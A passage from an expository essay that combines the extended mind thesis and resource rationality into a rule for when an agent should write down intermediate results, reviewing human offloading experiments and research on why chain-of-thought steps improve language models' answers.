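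Because speakers can repair misunderstandings, it can make sense to say less at first. Suppose a short description takes two seconds and fails one time in five, and clearing up a failure takes five more seconds. The short description then takes three seconds on average, so it is better than a four-second one that always works. If the listener couldn't ask, the speaker would have to choose between taking four seconds every time and leaving the listener confused a fifth of the time.

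Listeners also give feedback when nothing has gone wrong. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, studied a large collection of recorded English conversations, using a language model to estimate how predictable each word was from the words before it. Listeners said something like "yeah" or "mhm" about every 23 seconds. On average, the speaker's words became more predictable just before these responses and less predictable just after. Bergey and DeDeo suggest that by saying "yeah", the listener shows the speaker that they are following and are ready for something new. Sometimes the change came too quickly for the speaker to be reacting to the response, so the researchers think both people anticipate the change.

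Lieder and Griffiths reply to Dingemanse that they see no fundamental obstacle to extending their account to people who interact. That seems right, since Hawkins and colleagues had already built such a model. But the extension changes the account, because the best amount of effort for one person then depends on more than that person's abilities and surroundings.

### Which costs to count

Researchers who explain language by efficiency have to decide what counts as complexity or effort, and they may choose a measure because it makes language look efficient. In the colour study, the same languages fell 0.18 short of the best accuracy when complexity was measured in bits, but 0.70 short when it was measured by the number of common words. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, who defend this kind of explanation, also warn that researchers have to check whether it still holds when they relax the simplifying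 assumptions.

One reply to the worry that the bottleneck measure was chosen to suit colour words is that Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced it in 1999 as a general method of compression, almost two decades before the colour study. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) then applied the same model to names for artifacts and animals, and reproduced some aspects of how languages build up their animal categories. This is the right kind of test, because someone who picked the measure to suit colours would have no reason to expect it to work for animals.

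Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained neural networks to play a game in which one had to tell another which colour it had seen. The networks developed naming systems about as complex and accurate as those of human languages, but only when they used discrete symbols, like words, rather than a continuous signal. So the efficiency being measured isn't peculiar to human data. However, Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient naming is a general property of communication with discrete symbols. If they are right, languages could be efficient even if no speaker ever weighed effort against accuracy, which would make colour naming weaker evidence for resource rationality.

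The objection applies more strongly to models of single utterances. Hawkins and colleagues don't say exactly why considering another person's viewpoint is costly, and they tried a range of values for that cost without measuring it. Their simulation also gave every description the same small cost, however many words it had. Lieder and Griffiths argue that researchers must either measure such costs or test them on new data, and so far these experiments have only partly done so.

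Bits also may not measure effort very well. Bergey and DeDeo found that people take longer over words that carry more information, as they should if bits measure effort. A word that took 100 milliseconds longer than average carried about half a bit more, and a word that came after "um", "uh" or "like" carried 1.7 bits more. But information accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how long words took, and for about 0.2% among instances of the same word in different contexts.

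Some of the remaining variation comes from errors in the timings, which were about as large as the differences between words, and from context the language model didn't have, such as what the speakers could see. Bergey and DeDeo think there is also a deeper reason, which is that the effort of using language depends on more than the information it carries. For example, "John threw the trash out" is harder to process than "John threw out the trash" because "out" is further from its verb, yet the two sentences carry the same information if they are equally probable. Similarly, a teacher may pause to check before telling a student that their grade is an F, even though the exam went so badly that the F is no surprise.

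Bits measure how much a message narrows down the possibilities. They don't measure the work of arriving at the message or using it. The sentence "the answer is 29,842" carries the same information whether a pupil multiplied 347 by 86 or copied the number from a friend. A theory that treated language only as a channel could not accept that this work is separate, but Lieder and Griffiths can, since they already deny that a limit on information covers every kind of mental effort.

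### Messages to others and notes to oneself

How many bits a message needs also depends on what the reader already knows. In Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard's *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned. "I was just in Rome" is a good answer, because Bob can work out that it was sunny there and that she spent time outside. If he knows that it rained in Rome all week, the same answer leaves him as puzzled as before.

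People who write notes to themselves can rely on far more shared background than Alice can. The pupil who writes 2,082 in the middle of a multiplication doesn't add that it is 347 times 6, or that the next step is to work out 347 times 80. A stranger would need to be told both, but a minute later the pupil still remembers them and needs the note only for the four digits. A language model that reads its own chain of thought is in a similar position, because it has the same parameters as when it wrote the text, and therefore the same general knowledge and way of interpreting text.

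A speaker can save time by leaving more of the work to her listener, but someone who writes herself a careless note has to do the extra work of interpreting it later. She also can't ask her past self what it meant. If the pupil comes back to the page after a month and no longer remembers what 2,082 was for, the pupil has to work it out again.

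## Combining the two accounts into a rule for when to write

A fuller note would have spared the pupil that work but taken longer to write. Resource rationality can help decide whether the fuller note was worth the extra time, while the extended mind thesis addresses whether the note was part of the pupil's thinking. The two accounts can still be combined because neither treats the skull as an important boundary.

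### Memory as part of the environment

In 1955, Simon wrote that "what we call 'the environment' may lie, in part, within the skin". Lieder and Griffiths quote this remark and treat the mind's own structure and resources as part of the environment that a good way of thinking has to suit. A pupil who can remember only three digits has to plan around that limit, just as a pupil with a very small piece of paper does.

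In a footnote, Clark and Chalmers discuss a later version of Simon's idea, in which he suggested that memory is in effect an external resource that the real inner processes search much as they search the outside world. They approve of treating memory and the outside world alike, but suspect that on this view "the mind will shrink too small for most people's tastes".

The footnote shows a gap in the argument from parity. If Inga's memory and Otto's notebook play the same role, then either both are parts of a mind or neither is. Clark and Chalmers conclude that both are, because nearly everyone already counts Inga's memories as part of her mind. That is a reasonable starting point, but someone who agreed with Simon could accept every similarity between the two and conclude that neither is part of a mind.

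An agent can choose between memory and paper without settling this, but it needs to know how long each takes and how often each gives the right result.

### Whose resources count

The accounts conflict because Clark and Chalmers ask what a cognitive process consists of, while Lieder and Griffiths ask which process is worth using. Neither answer implies the other, since a very slow rotate button could be part of a player's thinking and still not be worth pressing.

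A more practical conflict is over which resources to count. Lieder and Griffiths' formula covers only the heuristics that a particular brain can carry out, and subtracts the cost of the mental resources they use. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, it seems the formula should cover the notebook as well as his brain.

Whether we count a notebook as part of the agent often makes no difference to when the agent should use it. Suppose Otto takes five seconds to look up an address in his notebook, and the address is nearly always right. We can describe the lookup as something Otto's brain does in an environment that contains a notebook, or as something the larger system of Otto and his notebook does by itself. Otto has the same options on both descriptions, and each option takes the same time and works equally often, so the same option is best.

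The boundary does matter if we count only the time and effort spent inside it. Suppose one member of a close couple needs a phone number, and can find it in ten seconds or get it from the other in three. If the interruption sets the other person back by twenty seconds, asking is faster for the person who needs the number but takes more of the couple's time overall.

The same problem is more obvious with language models. When a model spends two seconds writing a thousand tokens, the user has to wait and the company that runs the model pays for the electricity, but the model has nothing else to do in that time. It makes more sense to count everything that matters to the people the agent is meant to serve, wherever it happens, so that the decision doesn't depend on where the agent's mind ends. If we counted only what the model gives up, we might conclude that it should always write as much as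 it can.

### Is a chain of thought inside the model?

A language model has no skull, so even someone who thinks the boundary of the mind matters has no obvious place to draw it. The text the model writes before its answer could count as inside or outside.

The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues supports treating the chain of thought as internal. They describe the context window as a bare model's working memory, and liken files added by a harness to a notebook. The comparison with working memory is natural because the model doesn't have to decide to look at its chain of thought, whereas Otto has to take out his notebook and find the page. The chain of thought also largely meets Clark's criteria of availability, trust and easy access, although a model may sometimes disregard or correct what it has written.

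*Memory in the Loop* proposes that a store can be part of an agent's working memory if reading from it and writing to it are fast relative to a step of reasoning. The store becomes part of that memory when the agent's program is set up to consult it. By this test, a store inside the agent's process is eligible, while one across a network is an outside service that interrupts the reasoning. A chain of thought would pass easily, since the model reads it as it produces the next token.

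But the test gives odd results when processors change. On the B300, an average reasoned answer to a financial question takes about fifteen times as long as a network lookup. On the chip that Manohararajah and Thangarasa are designing, it would take less than half as long as the lookup. If we treat the whole answer as one step of reasoning, the network store would stop being part of the agent's mind when the processor got faster, even though the store hadn't changed. Speed clearly affects whether the agent should use the store, but it is much less clear that it determines whether the store is part of the agent.

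The case for treating the chain of thought as external starts from the difference between a procedure and the space needed to carry it out. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) compares a model's context window to the paper a person works on and to the tape of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows fixed rules while reading and writing symbols on an unlimited strip. On this view, the model's parameters contain the procedure, as a pupil's head contains the rules of multiplication, and the context window provides the space to carry it out.

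*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) likewise describes a chain of thought as moving results from hidden computation into a public sequence of tokens. Later computation can reuse or ignore these tokens, and they may be wrong. The paper also points out that the model rereads the stored tokens, not the characters on the user's screen. So even if the chain of thought is inside the model, a person sees only a copy of it.

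Other people can change a chain of thought before the model reads it back, much as someone could tamper with Otto's notebook. This is weak evidence that the chain of thought is outside the model, because researchers can also change hidden states, which are inside it. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a small model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found the position of the pieces in its hidden states and altered it, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

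Much of the disagreement arises because people use "the model" to mean different things. A chain of thought is outside the single pass through the layers that produces a token, but inside the repeated process that produces an answer. When the answer depends on the written steps, it seems better to call the repeated process the thinker, because no single pass contains the whole calculation. When the answer doesn't depend on them, there is little reason to count the steps as thinking. *The Library Theorem* sets a similar condition for files.

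Wherever we draw the boundary of the mind, the text is outside the pass that produced it and takes the model just as long to write. An agent needs only these two facts to decide whether to write.

### How people choose between memory and the screen

People make this kind of decision constantly, for example when they choose how many steps of a recipe to read at a time. *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis* (Gray, Sims and colleagues, 2006) studied how they do it. Participants had to copy a pattern of eight coloured blocks from one window on a computer screen to another, taking the blocks from a third. Grey boxes covered all three windows, and participants could uncover only one at a time, so they had to remember what they needed from the pattern while they placed the blocks.

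In the last and most informative of three experiments, the researchers varied how long participants had to wait for the pattern to appear after they moved the cursor to it. Six groups of 16 to 18 undergraduates each had a different delay. The results exclude the first ten of 48 trials to allow for practice.

| Delay before the pattern appeared | Looks at the pattern per trial | Length of first look | Blocks placed correctly after first look |
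|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 1.6 seconds | 2.0 |
| 0.2 seconds | 4.8 | 1.7 seconds | 2.4 |
| 0.4 seconds | 4.5 | 1.9 seconds | 2.5 |
| 0.8 seconds | 3.7 | 2.4 seconds | 2.9 |
| 1.6 seconds | 3.5 | 3.6 seconds | 3.1 |
| 3.2 seconds | 2.9 | 4.6 seconds | 3.6 |

When looking took longer, people looked less often, studied the pattern for longer and remembered more of it. Even an extra 0.2 seconds made a difference in the expected direction.

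The researchers wanted to test the idea that people avoid using their memory even when it would be quicker. The idea came from an earlier version of the task by Dana Ballard and colleagues, in which the whole pattern stayed visible. People usually looked twice for each block, once for its colour and once for its position. This took three seconds, while remembering both from a single look took 1.5 seconds. Gray and colleagues point out that people used the single-look method only near the end of a trial, when they might have learned the pattern from earlier looks, so the comparison may have been unfair.

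They proposed instead that people choose whatever takes the least time, whether the information comes from memory or the screen. To work out what this would look like, they built a simulation with realistic forgetting and realistic times for moving the mouse, shifting attention and recalling a block. They trained it on how many blocks to memorise at a time, using 100,000 trials at each delay. With no delay, it was fastest to begin by memorising two. With the longest delay, it was fastest to try to memorise all eight, even though some would be forgotten. At every delay, the best and worst numbers of blocks to memorise differed by only one or two seconds in a trial of 26 seconds or more.

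The simulation's predictions accounted for 97% or 98% of the variation between groups on each measure in the table. Such a close fit is easier to get with only six groups and measures that all rose or fell steadily with the delay. But the researchers fitted the simulation only to the number of blocks placed, and it also predicted the looking times and the number of looks. The simulation could sometimes select a slower option, so the results suggest that people come close to the fastest method, not that they always use it. The researchers didn't build a rival simulation designed to limit memory use, because nobody had described that idea precisely enough.

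Saving time at each step can also waste time overall. In an earlier study, Gray and Fu had people program a simulated video recorder. Some could see the programme details at a glance, some had to click on a box to see each one, and some had to memorise everything before they began. Those who memorised the details made the fewest errors, and those who had to click made the most. Clicking took 1 to 1.5 seconds, while trying to recall a half-learned detail took 0.5 to 1 second, so the people who had to click relied instead on memories that were often wrong. They saved about half a second each time but needed more attempts to finish.

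Gray and colleagues think their results bear on the claim that the environment is part of the cognitive system, because people seem indifferent to where information comes from. This supports equal treatment of memory and the screen when choosing between them, but it doesn't show that the screen is part of anyone's mind. A commuter who chooses between the bus and walking only by speed also treats them equally, though the bus isn't part of the commuter's body.

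### Too many reminders

Other experiments have found a consistent bias. In *Optimal Use of Reminders*, Gilbert, Bird and colleagues (2020) offered people points for remembering things and let them choose between relying on memory and setting reminders for a smaller reward.

In their task, numbered circles appear in a box on a screen, and the participant drags them to the bottom edge in numerical order. Ten of the 25 circles in each round are briefly blue, orange or pink when they first appear, and the participant must later drag each of these to the edge of the same colour instead. By the time their turn comes, they are yellow like the rest. The participant can try to remember where each of these circles goes, or can immediately move it next to the correct edge as a reminder.

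People typically get 50% to 60% of the special circles right from memory, and 90% to 100% with reminders. On nine of the rounds, they choose between 10 points per correct circle from memory and a smaller number, from 1 to 9, with reminders. On the other rounds they have to use one method or the other, which lets the researchers measure how well each person does with each. Reminders are worth using when they pay more than

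$$10\times\frac{\text{accuracy from memory}}{\text{accuracy with reminders}}$$

points per circle. Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022), in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, give the example of someone who gets 55% right from memory and 100% with reminders. Memory earns this person an average of 5.5 points per circle, so they should refuse reminders that pay 5 points and accept reminders that pay 6.

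In three experiments, Gilbert, Bird and colleagues found that people chose reminders more often than they should have, even when they could earn money by choosing well. People with the strongest bias tended to underestimate their own memory, and the bias disappeared when the researchers told participants which method was likely to score more. But underconfidence can't be the whole explanation. In one experiment, the researchers made some participants overconfident with easy practice rounds and positive feedback, and they still used too many reminders.

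Attempts to correct the bias by training have had mixed results. In *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, Engeler and Gilbert (2020) had people predict their scores in practice rounds and then told them how accurate the predictions were. This made people's estimates of their memory more accurate but did not significantly reduce their use of reminders. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, Ngai and Gilbert (2026) used a more sensitive version of the task and offered a bonus to the top half of scorers. Five practice rounds with predictions and feedback improved people's choices in two experiments, one with 164 people and one with 416. Making predictions without feedback did not help.

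Some of the extra reminders may not have been mistakes. The points don't account for the effort of remembering, and Ngai and Gilbert cite evidence that people avoid this effort less when they are paid for choosing well. People may also prefer a safe score to a risky one. In *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* (2022), Fröscher, Friedrich and colleagues found that participants were risk-averse when reminders were described in terms of gains. A person who values ease or safety could reasonably accept reminders for 5 points. But these preferences don't easily explain why simple advice about which method would score more removed the bias, so at least some of the bias seems to be error.

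These findings are compatible with those of Gray and colleagues. The people copying blocks could feel how long each look took, and needed only about ten trials to adjust. To choose well in the reminder task, people have to judge how often they would forget, which is harder.

### The rule

*Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (2024) comes closest to a general rule for such choices. It describes a simulated person who can keep something in memory, which uses up limited space, or set a reminder, which takes a little physical effort. The simulated person weighs this space and effort against the value of remembering. Like real people, they set more reminders when they have more to remember, and prefer to set them for valuable items. But the paper deals only with remembering, while an agent may also write to work something out or to inform someone else.

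The rule below covers these purposes too. It is put together here from the two accounts, and neither Clark and Chalmers nor Lieder and Griffiths propose it. An agent should write down an intermediate result when

$$V\,(p_w-p_0)+R+A>C$$

where:

- $V$ is how much better it is to succeed at the task than to fail.
- $p_w$ is the chance of success if the agent writes the result down.
- $p_0$ is the chance of success if it doesn't.
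- $R$ is the value of being able to reuse the written result in later tasks.
- $A$ is the value of the written result to anyone else who reads it.
- $C$ is the cost of writing and rereading it.

If we count failure as worth 0, an agent that doesn't write can expect $Vp_0$, and an agent that writes can expect $Vp_w+R+A-C$. Subtracting the first from the second gives the rule.

This is a version of the value of computation, applied to writing. It compares writing with continuing to think without writing. Both chances refer to the end of the task, because an agent that looks only one step ahead can miss the value of an intermediate result. Gray and Fu's participants made a similar mistake when they saved half a second by guessing.

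The extended mind thesis contributes less to the rule than resource rationality does. It gives a reason not to penalize a method for using paper or a file, and Lieder and Griffiths' view of the environment supports the same conclusion. Someone who thinks notebooks are never part of the mind can use the rule unchanged.

Suppose success is worth 1 and writing costs 0.08:

| Situation | Chance without writing | Chance with writing | Value to a reader | Total benefit | Decision |
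|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hard sum that nobody will check | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.15 | Write |
| An easy sum that nobody will check | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.02 | Don't write |
| An easy sum that a teacher will check | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.12 | Write |

If a teacher wants to see the working, writing out the easy sum becomes worthwhile, even though the teacher's request doesn't make the pupil more likely to get the right answer. If nobody will check the sum, writing is still worthwhile when the stakes are high enough, which here means that success is worth more than 4, because 2% of 4 is 0.08.

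Reuse can have the same effect. If the pupil will need the result for three more sums, and having it on paper is worth 0.03 each time, the total benefit of writing out the easy sum rises from 0.02 to 0.11. *Externalization in LLM Agents* argues that agents become more reliable when their designers move work out of the model into lasting structures that people can inspect and reuse. The rule's terms for reuse and readers cover these advantages, but they must also be large enough to justify the effort of writing.

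The rule applies exactly to the reminder task. For someone who gets 55% right from memory and 100% with reminders, reminders add 45% of 10 points, or 4.5 points per circle. Using them is therefore worthwhile if each circle earns 6 points with a reminder, because the person gives up only 4 points, but not if it earns 5, because the person gives up 5. So Gilbert and colleagues' results show that people depart from the rule, at least when only points matter.

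The rule has no separate term for what a note leaves out, because $p_w$ already includes the errors this causes. For example, a pupil who writes "about 2,000" instead of 2,082 will get the sum wrong, and subtracting a further amount for that distortion would count the same loss twice.

The rule can also help an agent choose between a short note and a long one. Suppose that for the hard sum, the long note still uses resources worth 0.08 and raises the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.75, while a shorter note uses resources worth 0.03 and raises the chance to 0.68. If success is worth 1, the long note has a net benefit of 0.07, compared with 0.05 for the short one. If success is worth only 0.5, the net benefits are −0.005 and 0.01, so only the short note is worth writing.

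An agent should count only the time and effort that writing adds. Keeping a number in memory also takes effort, so a note that relieves the agent of that effort may add very little. In Tetris, rotating a shape with the button can take less time than rotating it mentally, in which case the added time is negative. Using the rule also requires expressing time, effort and success in the same units.

Experiments can measure how large the rule's terms are in practice and test whether an agent that estimates them does better than one that always writes or never does. They could not show that the rule itself is wrong, because it only compares what an agent can expect from each option.

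Bad estimates can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting the easy sum right without writing, but believes its chance is only 80%. It will expect writing to improve its chances by 12 percentage points, so it will write and lose 0.06 each time. An agent that overestimates its chance on the hard sum, at 70% instead of 60%, will expect an improvement of only 5 points, so it will not write and will miss a net benefit of 0.07. Designers of artificial agents can reduce such errors by having the agent attempt many similar problems with and without writing, and counting how often it succeeds each way.

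## Why written steps can improve a language model's answer

A designer who counts successes can find out that a model does better when it writes its steps, but not why. It is puzzling that writing helps at all, because a chain of thought comes from the user's question and the model's own parameters and so brings no new data about the world. Similarly, a pupil multiplying 347 by 86 learns nothing new about those numbers by writing down 2,082, the product of 347 and 6.

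Written steps can help a language model even though its own text can't add to the information it has, because writing them can change how much the model computes before it answers. Similarly, a pupil asked to multiply two numbers has both from the start but still has to work out the product.

There are two main explanations for why written steps help. The problem may need more sequential steps than the model's layers can perform, or the model may have learned two facts without learning how they are connected.

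### A fixed number of layers

A transformer is a neural network with attention and a stack of layers. Each layer does a huge number of operations at once, but an operation that needs the result of another has to come after it. Suppose a model reads a long list of rearrangements of five cups in a row and has to work out where each cup ends up. Each rearrangement applies to the result of the previous ones, so a longer list needs more steps in sequence, while the number of layers stays the same. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each rearrangement, it only has to work out one rearrangement at a time.

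Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a model gains from writing different numbers of tokens. Their results are about what happens as the input, of $n$ tokens, gets longer:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, which probably excludes the cups |
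| About log *n* | Slightly more at most, and probably not whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
| About *n* | Every problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve in one reading, including the cups |
| About *n*² | Whether a route exists in the network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of *n* |

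For an input of 1,000 tokens, log *n* is about ten, so a few words of reasoning add little. Merrill and Sabharwal did not find a specific problem that a logarithmic number of steps would help solve.

Their main result compares a transformer with a Turing machine. If we ignore logarithmic factors,

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t)\subseteq\mathrm{CoT}(t)\subseteq\mathrm{TIME}(t^2+n^2)$$

Here $\mathrm{TIME}(t)$ is the set of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in about $t$ steps, and $\mathrm{CoT}(t)$ is the set that some transformer can solve by writing $t$ tokens. The first part holds because a transformer can imitate the machine, writing one token for each step and using attention to look up what it wrote earlier. The second part gives an upper limit on the problems a transformer can solve by writing $t$ tokens.

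*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for transformers that store each number with limited precision. Without written steps, the number of computations they can do in sequence depends on the number of layers, but writing $T$ steps raises it to $T$.

The word "probably" in the table marks claims that depend on conjectures most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard design. They show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them. They also concern inputs of unlimited length, so they don't establish whether a model with 28 layers needs written steps to follow five rearrangements.

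### Why models need steps for multiplication

The theorems do not explain why written steps help with multiplication. Circuits of a fixed depth can multiply numbers of any length, so in principle a transformer might do it without written steps, though in practice this is hard for transformers.

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) trace the difficulty to how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the question. The simplest example is parity, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Changing any one digit changes the answer. Earlier work by Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin showed that a transformer can represent such a problem for long strings only if its parameters are so finely balanced that a tiny change ruins the result, and training rarely finds such parameters. Written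 steps remove the difficulty because a model that has written "odd so far" needs only the next digit to take the next step.

Amiri and colleagues then proved how many steps are necessary, in a simplified model where each attention mechanism looks at only one position at a time. For parity, the number of written tokens has to grow at least in proportion to the number of digits. The argument runs roughly as follows:

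1. It is possible to fix some of the digits in such a way that they hold the attention of the whole network, whatever the remaining digits are.
2. Each written token can then depend on only a few of the remaining digits.
3. If there are far fewer tokens than digits, fixing some more digits settles every token, and therefore the answer, while other digits are still free to change.
4. But parity is never settled while even one digit can change, so there can't be far fewer tokens than digits.

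The same kind of limit applies to computing the middle digit of a product, finding the median of a list, and finding routes through a network. The choice of steps a model writes matters as well as their number. To multiply two $N$-digit numbers, the school method takes about $N^2$ steps, but Amiri and colleagues constructed a method that takes only about $N\log N$. For 1,000-digit numbers, that is roughly 10,000 steps instead of a million.

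The researchers also trained small transformers to compute the parity of strings of up to 500 digits. The models still succeeded when the researchers kept only every second or third step, but failed when many more were left out. This fits the behaviour of GPT-6 Astra, which leaves elementary steps out of its text. A model can do a few steps at a time internally, but if the theorem carries over to real models, a problem twice as long still needs about twice as much writing.

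It is uncertain whether the result carries over, because the proof covers the hardest inputs of each length and real attention can combine many positions at once. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether combining positions this way would allow much shorter chains that a model could also learn.

### How much a model can compute between tokens

Real models have a fixed number of layers, so we can also measure how much they could compute in sequence without writing. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) does this by breaking the computation into simple operations on one or two numbers. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because a machine can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. Adding 4,096 numbers has a depth of only 12. A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest sequence of such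 operations that doesn't pass through something readable, such as a written token.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits on depth for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The limit is 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion, so the limit is only 2.6 times as high for a model with 27 times as many parameters.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer:

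$$\text{depth}\approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big)$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the length of the list of numbers at each position, $S$ is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a model with 28 layers, lists of 2,048 numbers and a text of 16,384 tokens, the depth is 28 × (44 + 14 + 17), or 2,100. Doubling the length of the lists would add only 112 to the depth, while writing 1,000 tokens would allow a sequence of up to about 2.1 million operations.

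According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in words has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have instead enabled longer calculations by having models write more. Closed models may be different, but OpenAI's chief scientist has said that its current leading models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth.

Even a simple step of reasoning may take a great many of the operations counted in these figures, so a model with a depth of 17,000 can't necessarily carry a digit 17,000 times before it writes anything. The figures also depend on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts a whole block of text and revises it over several rounds. The model's depth is 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if the drafts count as readable, and 28.6 times if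 they don't. Passing hidden states forward in place of words similarly increases depth.

### Facts learned apart

A model can also fail at a problem that needs only two steps. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) give the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's article on France names Paris as the capital but doesn't usually mention the city's climate, which the article on Paris describes. A model that has learned from these articles may do better if it first writes that the capital is Paris, because it has often seen Paris and its climate together.

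Suppose A, B and C are statements that can be true or false. When A is true, B is true 90% of the time. C is true 90% of the time when B is true and 10% of the time when B is false, and A affects C only through B. Then

$$P(C\mid A)=0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$$

A model trained on examples of A with B and B with C, but never A with C, has all the information it needs to work out the probability of C given A. But its training never rewarded it for answering 0.82 when asked for that probability directly.

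Prystawski and colleagues proved that going through B is better when a model has seen only neighbouring pairs in a chain of variables. They assume that training also biases the model's estimates towards treating all values as equally likely. For pairs it has never seen together, the model has no data to correct this bias, so its direct guess in this example is 0.5. For pairs it has seen, its estimate is somewhere between the truth and 0.5. If it has learned 0.8 instead of 0.9 and 0.2 instead of 0.1, going through B gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. This is still too low, but much closer than 0.5 to the true value of 0.82.

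These estimates average over both possibilities for B, whereas a single chain of thought usually assumes one of them. If the model has learned the correct probabilities, it will give C a probability of 0.9 after writing that B is true and 0.1 after writing that B is false. The average squared error from one chain is 0.058, compared with 0.102 for the direct guess of 0.5. Averaging ten chains reduces the error to 0.006 but takes ten times as much writing.

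To test the idea beyond simple chains, Prystawski and colleagues generated networks of 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influenced others. They chose ten networks and trained small language models from scratch on a million samples from each. Each sample gave the values of only a few variables that were close together in the network. They also picked 25 pairs of strongly related variables in each network and never showed both variables of a pair in the same sample. They then asked the models to estimate one variable in a pair from the other, either directly or after writing out values for other variables.

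Writing out intermediate variables made the estimates much more accurate. It worked almost equally well whether the researchers chose the variables or the models did. Writing out the same number of irrelevant variables did not help.

The benefit depended on what the models had seen in training:

- When two variables had often appeared together, the direct estimate was already close to perfect, so there was little for written steps to improve.
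- When each sample showed nearly all the variables, writing intermediate steps gave no substantial advantage.
- When the samples grouped variables that had little influence on one another, the models did not learn reliable connections, so they had no good steps to write. They tended to give the overall frequency of the target variable instead.

Writing out steps could also reduce the amount of training a model needed. One model saw only small neighbourhoods in training and wrote out its steps. It reached a given accuracy with less than a third of the training needed by a model that answered directly, even though the second model had seen the relevant pairs together.

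This is strong evidence that models can use written steps to connect facts they learned separately, because the researchers controlled what the models had seen. It is weaker evidence about large models, which can sometimes connect such facts without writing. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, asked DeepSeek V3, a large open model, questions such as what the last letter of the Indian state of Haryana's capital is. It answered 61% correctly without writing any steps.

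### Analogies and interference

In *Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the same explanation on analogies. They gave arbitrary symbols hidden positions on a 25-square grid and trained transformers to complete analogies between the symbols. For example, if B was two squares to the right of A, the model had to name the symbol two squares to the right of C. The symbols belonged to two groups, and few training analogies involved both.

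Without written steps, the models had trouble with analogies across groups only when these made up less than one in 1,000 of the training problems. Even then, they did well if they first wrote down the relation between A and B and then applied it to C. So written steps can make up for a lack of relevant training problems, but a small number of such problems can make the steps unnecessary. Results were less clear with five Llama models trained on ordinary text. Written steps tended to help with analogies between distant subjects, but made one model worse.

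Russin and colleagues also studied whether taking one step at a time prevents interference, in which similar things get confused. They gave people two analogies mixed together, such as "library is to book as stable is to horse" and "story is to building as layer is to cake". People saw "library" and "story" in one box and "book" and "building" in another, and had to work out which words belonged together. The obvious pairs, "story" with "book" and "library" with "building", are both wrong.

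Some participants could press keys to switch between the two ways of pairing the words. They switched more often when the wrong pairs were misleadingly similar. This suggests that interference leads people to consider one possibility at a time. The switching alone doesn't show that doing so makes them more accurate, because people may simply switch more when a problem is hard.

### Words or extra passes

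Written steps might also improve the answer because they give the model extra passes through its layers, whatever the words are. In the experiment with networks of variables, irrelevant steps did not help, so the content mattered. But Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, found a task where meaningless filler tokens improved a model's answers.

"Let's Think Dot by Dot" tested whether small transformers could tell if any three numbers in a list added up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. With lists of twelve three-digit numbers, models that answered immediately got 66% right, which is close to guessing. Models that processed a row of dots before answering got 100% right.

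The dots helped because the task splits into parts that the model can do at the same time. It can use the position of each dot to add one pair of numbers, and then check whether a third number completes any of the sums. But a dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so the model can't use it to return a result to the bottom of the stack, as it can with the written token "2,082". Dots therefore let a model do more things at once without lengthening the sequence of steps it can take. Amiri and colleagues proved that, in their simplified model, the number of dots needed to compute parity grows faster than any fixed power of the number of digits.

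The models in this experiment also needed special training to use the dots. Half of their training examples spelled out the sum of each pair of numbers. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models that answered immediately. Nearly all the models trained on examples in which each step depended on earlier ones also failed to use the dots. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better on standard tests when given filler.

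Larger models now benefit without any such training. Brauer and colleagues added dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer, and measured how often two large open models answered correctly:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a known fact, such as Mozart's age at death | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two known facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find a letter in a name the model has to recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
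| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

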